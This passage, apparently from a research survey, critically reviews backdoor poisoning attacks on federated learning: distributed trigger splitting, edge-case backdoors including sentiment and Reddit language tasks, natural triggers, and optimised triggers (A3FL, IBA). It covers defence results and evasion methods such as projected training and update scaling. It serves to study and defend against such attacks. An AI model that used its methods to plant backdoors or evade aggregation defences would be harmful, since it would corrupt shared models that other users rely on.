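| Four clients, two neighbouring pieces each | 1/2 | 88.4% | 56.6% |

Four clients gain 35 points over the first row whether they split the trigger (third row) or not (second row). The original DBA experiments compared only the first and third rows, which makes the gain look like an effect of splitting. After the attack stops, the full trigger lasts longer than the pieces. Overlapping pieces last about as long as the full trigger and need half the pixels, which supports the idea behind the secret-sharing attack.

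The pattern holds well beyond this example. Adding attackers raised the success rate for every random seed in all 30 combinations of data, model and schedule that Lian and colleagues tested. Average gains ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 points. The largest came with 14 attackers; with four, the largest was 64.6 points. Splitting the trigger among a fixed number of attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points where the researchers judged that the split and unsplit versions had the same opportunity for tuning.

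In Lian and colleagues' tests on small convolutional networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the pieces of a split trigger initially trailed the full trigger by up to 56 points. They had chosen two passes of local training over the data to suit the full trigger, and this was often too little for the model to learn the pieces. With six passes, the pieces were ahead by 0.8 to 8.7 points on average. A piece may need more training because each poisoned image carries only a quarter of the trigger's pixels. When the clients with the full trigger poisoned only a quarter as many images, which made the total number of trigger pixels nearly equal, neither version was consistently better.

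Lian and colleagues also reproduced DBA's single-shot attack on CIFAR-10, with four attackers injecting scaled updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. After 100 further rounds, the split attack's success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of a single attacker with one injection, so DBA's reported advantage is real, but it came from injecting four times. Four clients with the full trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that single attacker. One client that injected the full trigger four times came within 6.1 points of those four clients and, judging by the averages, was about 7 points ahead of the split attack. This comparison is better evidence than the original appendix test, because the single attacker did not have to poison fewer images per update. However, the reproduction covers only CIFAR-10, and the largest reported gap, 89% against 21%, was on MNIST.

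Similarly, 14 clients with FCBA's combinations did slightly better than 14 clients with the full trigger, leading by 9.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 points on Fashion-MNIST after 100 honest rounds. Going from one attacker to 14 had added much more, 58.2 and 83.4 points respectively. This experiment used unscaled updates and random sampling, so it does not directly retest FCBA's result on traffic signs.

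### Why each piece becomes a trigger

Lian and colleagues measured the success rate of all 15 possible combinations of the trigger's four pieces and found that no model needed all four, although the name "distributed backdoor" suggests that all are required. The best single piece had a median 86% of the full trigger's success rate in models trained on pieces, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. One piece alone reached at least 80% success in 19 of the 60 models trained on pieces and in none of the 60 trained on the full trigger.

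This is mostly due to the training data. A DBA client trains on images with a single bar and the wrong label, so its model must learn to respond to that bar alone. Averaging combines several such responses in the global model, and the full trigger activates them all at once. A client with the full trigger always trains on the four bars together, so its model doesn't need to learn a separate response to each.

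Xie and colleagues had already found that single pieces work less well than the full trigger, but they presented the pieces as much weaker. In their MNIST examples, which they illustrated with heat maps of the image areas that influenced the model, no single piece changed the prediction, while the full trigger made the model classify a 4 as a 2. The additional examples in their appendix come from a model only six rounds into the attack, and pieces might become more effective as training continues. The strength of the pieces also varies between data sets, and on the loan records they observed that the success of single pieces kept rising during repeated poisoning.

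An attacker can exploit this by using one small bar instead of the full pattern. A defender who checks only whether the full trigger still works could miss the attack. Lian and colleagues examined 15 major-conference papers that used DBA to evaluate defences or as a baseline for new attacks, and none tested the pieces separately.

### Where the pieces are

DBA places its four bars close together. When Lian and colleagues moved the same bars to the four corners of the image, splitting became an advantage. The following differences are the success rate with pieces minus the success rate with the full trigger, both with four attackers, after 100 honest rounds:

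| Data and model | Bars close together | Bars in the corners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −9.6 points | +16.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −16.5 points | +10.0 points |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −7.0 points | +18.5 points |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | −1.3 points | +2.6 points |

In each of these four settings, the corner pieces outperformed the full trigger for all five seeds. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, moving the bars raised the split attack's success by 28.5 points but the full trigger's by only 2.3. With the bars eight pixels apart, the result was in between, at +3.8 points. The benefit therefore depends on combining splitting with spacing.

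Xie and colleagues had found the opposite in their single-shot tests. Pieces in the four corners gave low success rates on all three image data sets, while bars with no gap between them produced backdoors that faded faster on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. They suggested that convolutional networks, which process small neighbourhoods of an image, could not recognise a trigger spread that widely. But if each piece works as a trigger of its own, the network doesn't have to recognise the whole. The two experiments also differ in several ways that could affect the result. Xie and colleagues had each client inject one heavily scaled update and used higher learning rates, whereas the corner tests by Lian and colleagues used repeated, unscaled updates. Even in the tests by Lian and colleagues, the corner pieces did badly on the small MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks after two passes of local training,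 and they did not try more passes on those networks.

No one has yet established why the corners help. Moving the bars there both increases the distance between them and brings them closer to the edges of the image. Xie and colleagues showed that position matters independently of distance by moving the whole DBA pattern across MNIST images. The attack worked worst near the centre, where the trigger covers pixels that the model needs to recognise the digit.

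### Results under defences

Lian and colleagues tested whether splitting a trigger makes updates less conspicuous by measuring how many a server accepted under three defences. They used Multi-Krum, which keeps updates that lie close to their neighbours, and FLAME and FLTrust, which judge updates by their direction. On CIFAR-10, all three accepted a smaller share of updates from clients with a split trigger than from clients with the full trigger. FLTrust, for example, accepted 58.2% of the split-trigger updates and 63.5% of the full-trigger updates. The attack success rate was 3.0% to 8.8% for the split trigger and 9.4% to 27.7% for the full trigger. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the defences kept the success rate of every version below 3%, although FLAME accepted slightly more of the split-trigger updates. Clipping the updates and adding a small amount of noise stopped neither attack on CIFAR-10,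 where the success rates were 60.7% for the split trigger and 71.5% for the full trigger.

Repairing a finished model might remove the full trigger but leave a piece of it that still works. Lian and colleagues tried three repairs on CIFAR-10 models, each with 100 clean images. Retraining on the clean images had almost no effect on the backdoor, even when they first pruned inactive parts of the network. Neural Cleanse worked better. It searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the target label, then retrains the model on correctly labeled images that carry this pattern.

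With the bars close together, Neural Cleanse cut the success of the split attack on ResNet-18 from 86.4% to 11.7%, and that of the full trigger from 87.0% to 20.9%. It also suppressed the individual pieces, and no piece still worked in a model where the full trigger had stopped working. With the bars in the corners, the split attack's success fell only from 92.7% to 58.4%, while the full trigger's fell from 85.7% to 35.4%, widening the gap between them from 7 to 23 points. DBA's usual layout, with the bars close together, is therefore an easy test for this kind of defence. Across the tested models, the repair also lowered main-task accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points, even where it suppressed the backdoor.

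### Random sampling and the original claims

In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, where the server samples attackers at random, DBA did worse than the fixed pattern with the same number of attackers and trigger pixels. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 37.8%, compared with 58.2% for the fixed pattern. On FEMNIST, it was 0.2%, compared with 65.2%. DBA's success rate never stayed above 50% after the attack ended, while the fixed pattern's did for 263 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 48 rounds on FEMNIST.

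Dao and colleagues attribute this to the loss of coordination. In the original experiments, all the pieces of the trigger entered the model together in every round of the repeated attack. With random sampling, the server may receive one piece in one round and a different piece several rounds later. Dao and colleagues found that DBA became stronger and more durable when they forced the attackers to take part in the same rounds.

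Coordination is probably not the whole explanation. When Lian and colleagues put all four attackers in every round, the pieces had no clear advantage over the full trigger on CIFAR-10. On ResNet-18 the two were nearly equal at the end of the attack, and the pieces were 6 points behind after 100 honest rounds. The pieces also matched the full trigger at the end of the attack with random sampling, so random sampling does not always put DBA at a disadvantage. The failure on FEMNIST resembles what happened on the small MNIST networks when the clients trained too briefly to learn the pieces. Dao and colleagues also used a small network on FEMNIST, and longer local training might have improved the result.

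Their benchmark also includes RFA and FoolsGold, the defences that DBA originally appeared to evade. With equal numbers of attackers, DBA had no advantage against either. On CIFAR-10, DBA reached 61.6% under RFA and the fixed pattern reached 81.0%. Under FoolsGold, the figures were 22.6% and 86.5%. Lian and colleagues did not test these two defences, so this is the most direct evidence against the original claim of stealth.

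Lian and colleagues tested only image patches under plain FedAvg, always with four pieces, and did not test semantic triggers, text, or attacks that optimise the trigger during training. They ran only five seeds per setting, too few to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance even when all five agree. They added the corner layout, the repairs and the reproduction of DBA's single-shot attack after seeing the main results, and they describe this evidence as exploratory. A software error spoiled their first CIFAR-10 defence runs, which they corrected and repeated. Their single attacker was fairly basic. They tried Neurotoxin, a method for making one attacker's backdoor last longer, but their version did no better than ordinary poisoning and may have been poorly tuned.

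The main result is still hard to dispute, because adding attackers helped in every setting and for every seed. Xie and colleagues were right that a group of clients can plant a stronger and more persistent backdoor than one client, but the group usually doesn't need to split the trigger. An attacker with four clients and a compact pattern would generally do as well giving each one the full trigger. Splitting is more useful when the pieces are far apart, or when the attacker wants several small triggers that work separately.

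## Backdoors that act on rare but natural inputs

An attacker can also aim a backdoor at inputs that honest clients rarely train on. *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) calls this an edge-case backdoor. The paper responds to Sun and colleagues, who had questioned whether model replacement still works against clipping and a little noise. It reports that edge-case backdoors work when only 0.5% to 1% of clients are malicious, sometimes with poisoned data alone.

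### What counts as an edge case

An edge case is a natural input with very low probability under the data distribution. For a model trained on modern American digits, a seven written by a nineteenth-century Swedish priest is an edge case. Formally, let $P_X$ be the distribution of inputs. A set of labelled examples $\mathcal{D}_{edge}$ is a $p$-edge-case example set if

$$P_X(x) \le p \quad \text{for every } (x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_{edge}$$

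for some small $p > 0$. The definition puts no condition on the labels, so the attacker can choose them freely. Wang and colleagues exclude $p = 0$ because inputs from entirely outside the distribution are easier to detect, although the inequality on its own would still admit them. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*, later built an attack on the excluded case, with out-of-distribution data as both the poisoned examples and the trigger.

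Nobody knows $P_X$ for real images, so the attacker has to estimate it. Wang and colleagues run ordinary examples through a trained classifier and fit a Gaussian mixture, with one component per class, to the outputs of a late layer. The mixture gives a density for any candidate input. The Swedish digits scored far lower than ordinary MNIST test digits. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Attack of the Tails* (2020), one referee objected that almost any data from outside MNIST would score low, and found the construction of edge-case sets loosely defined.

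Edge cases must be rare, while semantic triggers, such as racing stripes on a car, are natural features that can be common. For example, many honest clients could hold correctly labelled pictures of green cars. An edge case also need not be marked by any single feature. The Swedish sevens differ from other sevens in their general style. The two categories overlap because a semantic trigger can also be a rare feature, such as an unusual hat.

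### Why honest clients seldom correct the model

An honest client's update reduces the model's error on that client's own examples. If no honest client has a picture of a certain kind of aeroplane, none of their updates directly corrects the label the model gives to such pictures. The label can still change, but only as a side effect of training on other images.

Wang and colleagues tested whether honest training erases the backdoor by giving some honest clients correctly labelled edge cases. In one version, the attacker held half of the edge-case examples and about 2% of honest clients held the rest. In another, the attacker held a tenth and about 5% of honest clients held the rest. The attack weakened on all five tasks as the honest share grew, which is consistent with honest training erasing the backdoor. The attack was still fairly strong with an even split, but few honest clients held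 edge cases in that version. On CIFAR-10 they were about four of 200 clients, so a server that samples ten clients per round would select one of them only about once in five rounds. A feature that many clients see regularly would be harder to attack.

### Three levels of access

An attacker with the least access can only poison a client's data. The poisoned data combine mislabeled edge cases with correctly labeled ordinary examples. On CIFAR-10, the attack was weak when the data contained too few edge cases or only edge cases. Wang and colleagues offer the shortage of edge cases as one reason data poisoning had failed in earlier work. They recommend that edge cases make up more than half of the data, though their own digit attack used 66 edge cases and 100 ordinary images.

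An attacker who also controls the training can keep the local model close to the global model. The method is projected gradient descent. The client trains as usual, and whenever its model $L$ has moved further than a chosen radius $\delta$ from the global model $G^t$, it pulls the model back to the edge of that radius:

$$L \leftarrow G^t + \delta\,\frac{L-G^t}{\lVert L-G^t\rVert_2}$$

The attacker then continues training from the projected model, searching for a backdoored model within the permitted distance. Clipping by the server, in contrast, only shortens a finished update. Projecting once every ten training steps worked better than projecting after each one.

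The strongest version adds model replacement. The attacker trains within a much smaller radius and then scales up the update. On CIFAR-10, the server clipped updates at a length of 2 and the attacker trained within a radius of 0.1, which left room to scale the update twentyfold. To choose the right scaling factor, this attacker needs a good estimate of the total number of examples held by the clients in the round.

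### The five tasks and the defences

| Data | Edge-case inputs | Attacker's output | Clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" | 200 |
| EMNIST digits | sevens from Swedish church records | "1" | 3,383 |
| ImageNet | people in traditional Cretan costume | a randomly chosen class | 1,000 |
| Sentiment140 tweets | positive tweets about the director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" | 1,948 |
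| Reddit | sentence openings about Athens | a disparaging word, as in "Roads in Athens are terrible" | 80,000 |

The edge-case sets were small. For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 photographs of Southwest planes, kept 49 for testing and rotated every image to get four versions. For the tweets, they had 200 training examples and 120 test examples. All five global models had already reached a reasonable accuracy before the attack started, 77.7% for CIFAR-10.

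In most tests, one attacker took part in every tenth round. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues also varied the interval from every round to every hundredth, and in separate runs let the server sample at random from a population in which 0.5% to 5% of clients were malicious. At 0.5%, there is one malicious client, which the server picks about once in 20 rounds. Less frequent attacks took longer, but even the least frequent gradually planted the backdoor if training went on long enough. The paper reports success rates almost entirely as curves over the rounds, so they can be compared only roughly with the percentages in other studies.

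These are the outcomes on CIFAR-10 and the tweets against four defences. Krum, the strictest, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

| Defence | Poisoned data only | Training kept near the global model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norm clipping | succeeds slowly | succeeds |
| RFA | succeeds slowly | succeeds |
| Multi-Krum | fails on images, succeeds on tweets | succeeds |
| Krum | fails | succeeds |

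The results in the last column hold with and without scaling, except that Wang and colleagues did not test scaling against Krum. When Krum picks the malicious update, that update becomes the next global model even if the attacker has not scaled it, so Krum can make the attack stronger. Attacks that only poisoned the training data tended to produce large updates, which Krum rejected. Clipping and RFA only slowed these attacks, because the attacker could add a little of the backdoor in each round it joined.

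The attacker in the last column knew a lot about the defence. A radius of 2 evaded clipping on CIFAR-10 but failed against Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA, so Wang and colleagues used a smaller radius that shrank further from round to round. A real attacker would have to guess these values or find them by trial. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the attack beats every defence. Adding enough noise to the global model stopped the backdoor but reduced accuracy. Smaller networks were harder to backdoor but also less accurate on the main task.

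### What the theory proves

Wang and colleagues prove three results about backdoors in neural networks in general, none of which depends on federated averaging. The main theorem links backdoors to adversarial examples. It concerns a fully connected network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and whose weight matrices have norm at most 1. Suppose that for every edge case $x$ there is a change of length less than $\varepsilon$ that makes the network give the attacker's label. The attacker can then build the backdoor by altering the weights $W_l$ of a single layer $l$ to new weights $W_l'$ that meet two conditions:

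- For every ordinary example, the layer gives the same output as before.
- For every edge case, the layer gives the output it used to give for the altered version of that input.

The later layers are unchanged, so they turn the second kind of output into the attacker's label, even though nobody has altered the input. The conditions are linear equations in the new weights. They have a solution if the activations entering the layer are linearly independent across all examples, ordinary and edge-case, and the smallest solution satisfies

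$$\lVert W_l - W_l'\rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{|\mathcal{D}_{edge}|}}{\rho_l}$$

where $\rho_l$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of those activations. If tiny alterations fool the network, a small change of weights can be enough for a backdoor. A lower bound in the same theorem works in the other direction: if an edge case and an ordinary example produce nearly the same activations, the layer needs a large change to treat them differently. This is an argument for choosing inputs far from the ordinary data.

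Linear independence is a demanding assumption because the layer needs at least as many inputs as there are examples. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would require a layer more than 50,000 units wide. A NeurIPS referee doubted that the assumption holds in practice, because activations in trained networks are usually highly correlated.

Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. Their theorem supports this for a defender who wants a model for which no backdoored model has similar weights. It does not show that an attacker can move the global model to the backdoored weights when the server limits or rejects updates.

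In the second result, Wang and colleagues show that detection is NP-hard. The defender has the finished network $f$ and a function $g$ that gives the correct output for every input, and must decide whether the two differ anywhere on $[0,1]^n$. The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each. From any such formula, they construct a network that outputs zero everywhere unless the formula has a solution. Checking whether this network differs from the constant zero therefore decides whether the formula has a solution, and no known algorithm does that efficiently in every case.

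NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and networks produced by ordinary training may be much easier to check than networks built from logical formulas. The proposition also counts any disagreement between $f$ and $g$ as a backdoor, including unintentional errors, and requires certainty over all inputs. A practical defender would be satisfied with finding most backdoors and could look for evidence in the updates as well as in the finished model.

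The third result is that a backdoor can lie in a region so small that gradient-based searches will almost certainly miss it. The example uses inputs spread uniformly over $[0,1]^n$ and two functions that are both zero, with zero gradient, outside the region. The printed proof defines the region as the inputs whose average coordinate is at least 1/2, but a uniform input falls there half the time. Raising the threshold to 3/4 fixes this, since Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the probability by $e^{-n/8}$, which is below one in 100,000 for $n = 100$. Even then, the example only shows that such backdoors exist. Real images are far from uniform, and a trained backdoor need not leave the function perfectly flat around the region.

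### The fairness objection

A server that rejects unusual updates to stop edge-case backdoors will also reject updates from honest clients with unusual data. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* raised this possibility, and Wang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 by dividing the Southwest pictures between the attacker and ten honest clients. Krum never selected an update from these eleven clients. Multi-Krum accepted some, mainly when several of the ten honest clients appeared in the same round, but much less often than it accepted updates from other clients.

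A second experiment measured the effect on the model, using 91 honest clients with random shares of CIFAR-10. One of them also held 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW air. The attacker poisoned its data for 50 rounds. The experiment measured fairness as the lowest accuracy on any client's data divided by the highest, so a ratio of 1 means the model is equally accurate for all clients. Krum excluded both the attacker and the client with the WOW planes. The global model then could not recognise those planes, and the fairness ratio was lower than with no defence. Without a defence, the model learned both the WOW planes and the backdoor.

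Noise had a similar effect. As its level rose, accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes fell faster than accuracy on the ordinary test set.

The objection is sound in principle, but Krum is an extreme case because it discards all updates but one in every round. The client in the second experiment also had an unusually large amount of data. An equal share of CIFAR-10 is about 550 images, and the extra pictures more than doubled that. Wang and colleagues found elsewhere in the paper that clients with more data produce longer updates, which may be part of the reason Krum rejected this client's update. The results for Multi-Krum are better evidence because it keeps most updates and still disadvantaged the honest holders.

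*Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that most defences assume honest clients' updates lie close together and malicious ones lie outside the cluster, which holds only for IID data. Clipping avoids part of this problem because it shortens an unusual update without removing it from the average. But attacks that used only poisoned data got past clipping and other defences.

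### Persistence depends on the data set

Dao and colleagues included edge-case data poisoning in their benchmark, under the same conditions as the fixed pixel pattern. These are its attack success rates at the end of the attack, with the lifespan in rounds in brackets:

| Aggregation | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 46.6% (0) | 91.6% (198) |
| Norm clipping | 46.8% (0) | 93.8% (184) |
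| Median | 50.7% (26) | 88.5% (50) |
| Trimmed mean | 57.3% (15) | 93.0% (36) |
| RFA | 54.0% (39) | 96.5% (139) |
| Krum | 32.5% (0) | 96.5% (132) |

Under FedAvg on FEMNIST, the edge-case backdoor lasted four times as long as the pixel pattern. On CIFAR-10, the pixel pattern lasted 263 rounds and the edge-case backdoor lasted 0. Dao and colleagues conclude that persistence depends on the data set but that edge cases generally last longer. They suggest this is because a model has to memorise a fixed pattern, while edge cases have features that generalise and that ordinary training disturbs less.

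The word "generally" is hard to justify from these figures. Even on FEMNIST, the pixel pattern outlasted the edge cases under RFA and the trimmed mean. The lifespan of zero on CIFAR-10 is not clear evidence of rapid forgetting, because the backdoor peaked at 50.5% under FedAvg, barely above the 50% threshold for lifespan. It would score zero even if it then stayed at 45% indefinitely.

The results for Krum support Wang and colleagues more strongly. On FEMNIST, Krum held the pixel pattern to 0.2% but let the edge-case backdoor reach 96.5%, more than under plain averaging. The attackers here only poisoned their data, which was not enough to get past Krum in the original experiments. They made up 10% of clients, a far larger share than Wang and colleagues needed.

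### Natural triggers that need not be rare

*Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) studies triggers that look natural and can be common. Its attack, SABLE, makes a hair-colour classifier label anyone in sunglasses as black-haired, and makes a traffic-sign classifier misread a stop sign with a small blue hat above it. Sunglasses are an everyday semantic trigger, while the hat is closer to an edge case because few honest clients would have a photograph of a stop sign with one. The researchers used an image-editing model to add the sunglasses and hats to existing pictures, and discarded edits with obvious flaws.

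Because every edited picture has an unedited original, the malicious clients can train on pairs. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{class} + \lambda_{sep}\max\left(0,\ \mu - \lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2^2\right) + \lambda_{reg}\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}$$

The first term penalises errors on ordinary and triggered images. In the second, $\phi$ is the network's last internal representation, $x$ is an original image, and $x'$ is its edited version. This term pushes the two representations apart until their squared distance reaches $\mu$, so the network learns to respond to the sunglasses rather than the face. $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ penalises distance from the global model, much as constrain-and-scale does.

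Two of eight clients were malicious, and all eight took part in every round. The comparison attack trained on clean and triggered images without the two extra terms, and neither attack scaled its updates. These are the success rates for the comparison attack and then SABLE:

| Aggregation | Hair colour, ResNet-18 | Hair colour, VGG-16 | Traffic signs, VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 77.2% / 81.3% | 91.6% / 91.7% | 96.6% / 100% |
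| Trimmed mean | 80.0% / 86.5% | 84.7% / 83.6% | 97.8% / 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1% / 84.5% | 79.1% / 94.5% | 63.4% / 98.4% |
| FLAME | 59.3% / 59.8% | 70.3% / 80.2% | 98.8% / 99.4% |
| FilterFL | 62.1% / 87.8% | 57.6% / 78.1% | 89.8% / 90.0% |

FilterFL is a 2025 defence that tries to extract and exclude the backdoor part of each update. SABLE's advantage over the comparison attack is largest under Multi-Krum, but main-task accuracy with ResNet-18 was also lower there, at 79.5% compared with 89.9% under the comparison attack. The two attacks did about equally well under plain averaging.

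Herath and colleagues argue that tests with corner patches substantially underestimate the threat from natural triggers. Their tables measure the benefit of the extra training terms and don't test this claim directly, because both attacks used natural triggers rather than patches. The attackers also supplied a quarter of all updates, far more than the 0.5% to 1% of clients in the edge-case experiments. In a separate test with ten clients, SABLE's success rose steadily as the malicious share grew from 10% to 40%, reaching 100% at 40% under FedAvg, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. A common trigger may well need a large share of attackers, since honest clients with photos of people in sunglasses would keep training the model on those people's real hair colour.

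## Triggers optimised against the current global model

In all the attacks described so far, the attacker chooses the trigger first and then trains the model to respond to it. But a malicious client receives the global model in every round it joins, so it can search for a trigger that this model already tends to classify as the target class. The backdoor then requires a smaller change to the weights, so less of the malicious update has to remain after averaging.

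Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat a score of 6 for "cat" and 2 for "bird", and picks the class with the highest score. An arbitrary white patch hardly affects the scores, so the poisoned updates have to close a gap of 4. If the attacker first adjusts the patch's colours until the bird score rises to 5, the updates only have to close a gap of 1. The attacker finds these colours by ordinary gradient descent on the trigger's pixels, keeping the model's weights fixed.

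### A3FL

A trigger that works on the attacker's own model may fail on the global one. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A3FL*, show this for F3BA, an earlier attack that also optimises its trigger. F3BA reached 100% success on the malicious client's local model immediately, but stayed below 20% on the global model for the first few rounds. The honest updates move the global model in directions the attacker cannot predict. A3FL therefore prepares for an unfavourable case, in which the server knows the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. The attacker looks for the pattern $\delta$ that solves

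$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\left[\mathcal{L}(x\oplus\delta,\,y^*;\,G^t)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(x\oplus\delta,\,y^*;\,G')\right]$$

$$\text{where}\quad G'=\arg\min_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\left[\mathcal{L}(x\oplus\delta,\,y;\,G)\right]$$

In words, the pattern should make two models give the target label $y^*$: the current global model $G^t$, and a copy $G'$ that the attacker has trained to give the correct label $y$ despite the trigger. $D_i$ is the malicious client's data, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the copy. The client proceeds as follows:

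1. It copies the global model to get a starting point for $G'$.
2. It takes a batch of its own images and adjusts the trigger for several steps, so that both models lean further towards the target label.
3. It trains $G'$ for one step to classify the triggered images correctly.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, it adds the trigger to part of its data, trains its local model as usual and sends the update.

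If $G'$ forgot the trigger completely, the search might find no pattern that works on both models. A3FL therefore lowers $\lambda$ as the copy grows less similar to the global model.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack with 100 clients, ten of them sampled per round, and let the attacker act only in the last 100 of 2,000 rounds. The trigger was a 5-by-5-pixel square in the corner of the image. On CIFAR-10, with norm clipping and a single malicious client, they report an attack success rate of 99.75%, compared with 13.9% for the best of four other attacks. The server would have sampled that client only about ten times. Main-task accuracy fell by at most 0.28 points under any of the twelve aggregation methods in that comparison.

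In A3FL, the model copy that forgets the trigger contributes little to the attack's immediate success. With 20 malicious clients and plain FedAvg, the success rate at the end of the attack was 100% with or without the copy, so most of A3FL's initial strength must come from the simpler part of the method, the search against the current global model. After 1,000 further rounds, the success rate was 84.7% with the copy and 69.0% without it.

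### IBA

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *IBA*, replace the patch with a generator, a neural network that takes an image and produces a faint perturbation covering all of it. Each image gets its own perturbation. The attack has two phases. First, the malicious client trains the generator $g_\xi$, with parameters $\xi$, to fool its local model $f_w$:

$$\min_{\xi}\ \sum_{x}\mathcal{L}\left(f_w(x+g_\xi(x)),\,y^*\right)\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert g_\xi(x)\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

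The condition means that no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. During this phase, the client trains its local model honestly and sends honest updates. It starts poisoning only when the generator's success on the local model exceeds 85%. From then on, it trains the local model on a mixture of clean and triggered images:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{x}\left[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}\left(f_w(x),\,y\right)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}\left(f_w(x+g_\xi(x)),\,y^*\right)\right]$$

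Usually $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, so ordinary and backdoored images count equally. The client retrains the generator from time to time as the global model changes. Nguyen and colleagues also combine the attack with projected gradient descent, which the edge-case attacks use to stay close to the global model. They also combine it with a method that changes only the weights that honest clients rarely change.

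In the main experiments, one malicious client took part in every tenth round. Under FedAvg, the attack success rate was 87.1% on CIFAR-10, 99.1% on MNIST and 94.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. Main-task accuracy was 0.2 to 1.6 points lower than without an attack.

Nguyen and colleagues present the triggers as nearly invisible, but their visibility depends on $\varepsilon$, the limit on how much a trigger can change each pixel. This limit starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 0.1% per round towards 0.05. At that rate, it would still be about 0.18 after 500 rounds, the length of most of the plotted runs, and would need about 1,800 rounds to reach 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.18 is easy to see, so the triggers behind the reported success rates may have been more visible than the final limit suggests.

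Several attacks adapt this idea. *FTA* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also trains a generator, to make triggered inputs look natural when the model is in use. *PFedBA*, the attack in *Lurking in the shadows* (2024), targets personalised federated learning, in which clients adapt the global model to their own data. It looks for a trigger whose training gradients and losses match those of the main task. For tabular data from internet-connected devices, the trigger is a set of values for selected columns.

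### A comparison under common conditions

Dao and colleagues included both attacks in their benchmark. These are the success rates under FedAvg:

| Data | Fixed pattern | A3FL | IBA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 96.9% | 100.0% |
| FEMNIST | 65.2% | 60.1% | 97.6% |

On CIFAR-10, IBA also reached 100% under six of the seven robust aggregation rules tested. Dao and colleagues conclude that both attacks are weaker on small greyscale images, which leave less room for the search. The table supports this for A3FL, which did slightly worse on FEMNIST than a pattern that needs no search, but IBA lost only 2.4 points. A3FL could change just 16 of the 784 pixels in a FEMNIST image, while IBA could change every pixel a little, so the size of the trigger may matter more than the type of image.

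### How much of the effect needs a backdoor

Dao and colleagues also observed success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker began poisoning its local model. They conclude that the triggers act as universal adversarial perturbations, which are patterns that fool an unpoisoned model on most images. The model has no backdoor at that point, so these early successes come entirely from weaknesses left by ordinary training.

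An unpoisoned model would not normally classify an image as a bird because it contains a white square, so when a fixed pattern succeeds, the poisoned updates are mostly responsible. An optimised trigger could reach the same success rate whether the attacker changed the model a lot or hardly at all. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that an attacker who can edit the input could skip the poisoning. This objection is much stronger for optimised triggers, since the attacker has already computed something close to an adversarial example.

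IBA's final success rate on CIFAR-10 was 87.1%, but here too the poisoning may have added much less than 87 points. The generator has to fool an honestly trained local model 85% of the time before the poisoning starts. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 85% threshold applies to the attacker's local model and $\varepsilon$ is largest at the beginning.

The same doubt applies to persistence. If a trigger already worked before the attack, honest training may have little to overwrite, and a long lifespan would not show that a backdoor had survived.

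#### The missing control

To separate the two effects, a researcher could run the same federated training twice, with the same clients, data and sampling order. The malicious clients would carry out the same trigger search in both runs, but send poisoned updates in the first and honest updates in the second. The success rate in the second run measures the effect of the adversarial perturbation alone, and the difference between the two rates measures what the poisoning adds.

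The researcher has to repeat the trigger search in the honest run. Otherwise, a trigger tuned to the poisoned model might fail on the clean one simply because the two networks differ, which would make the backdoor look more important than it is. To test persistence, the researcher could then freeze both triggers and continue with honest training only.

Studies of ordinary centralised training have made comparisons of this kind. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) applied targeted perturbations to a classifier trained on clean data and to one trained on data of which 1% was poisoned. Four different networks served to compute the perturbations, which could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels:

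| Network used to compute the perturbation | Clean classifier | Poisoned classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40.9% | 81.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.8% | 84.1% |
| ResNet18 | 61.4% | 96.8% |
| PreResNet18 | 75.5% | 96.5% |

On average, poisoning raised the success rate from 55.4% to 89.7%, so more than half of the final rate was achievable without it. The gain was smallest, at 21 points, when the perturbations came from a network of the same design as the classifier, PreResNet18. A malicious client in federated learning is in an even better position because it has the global model itself. But these perturbations were computed separately for each image, which is easier than finding a single patch for all images, so the figures do not apply directly to A3FL.

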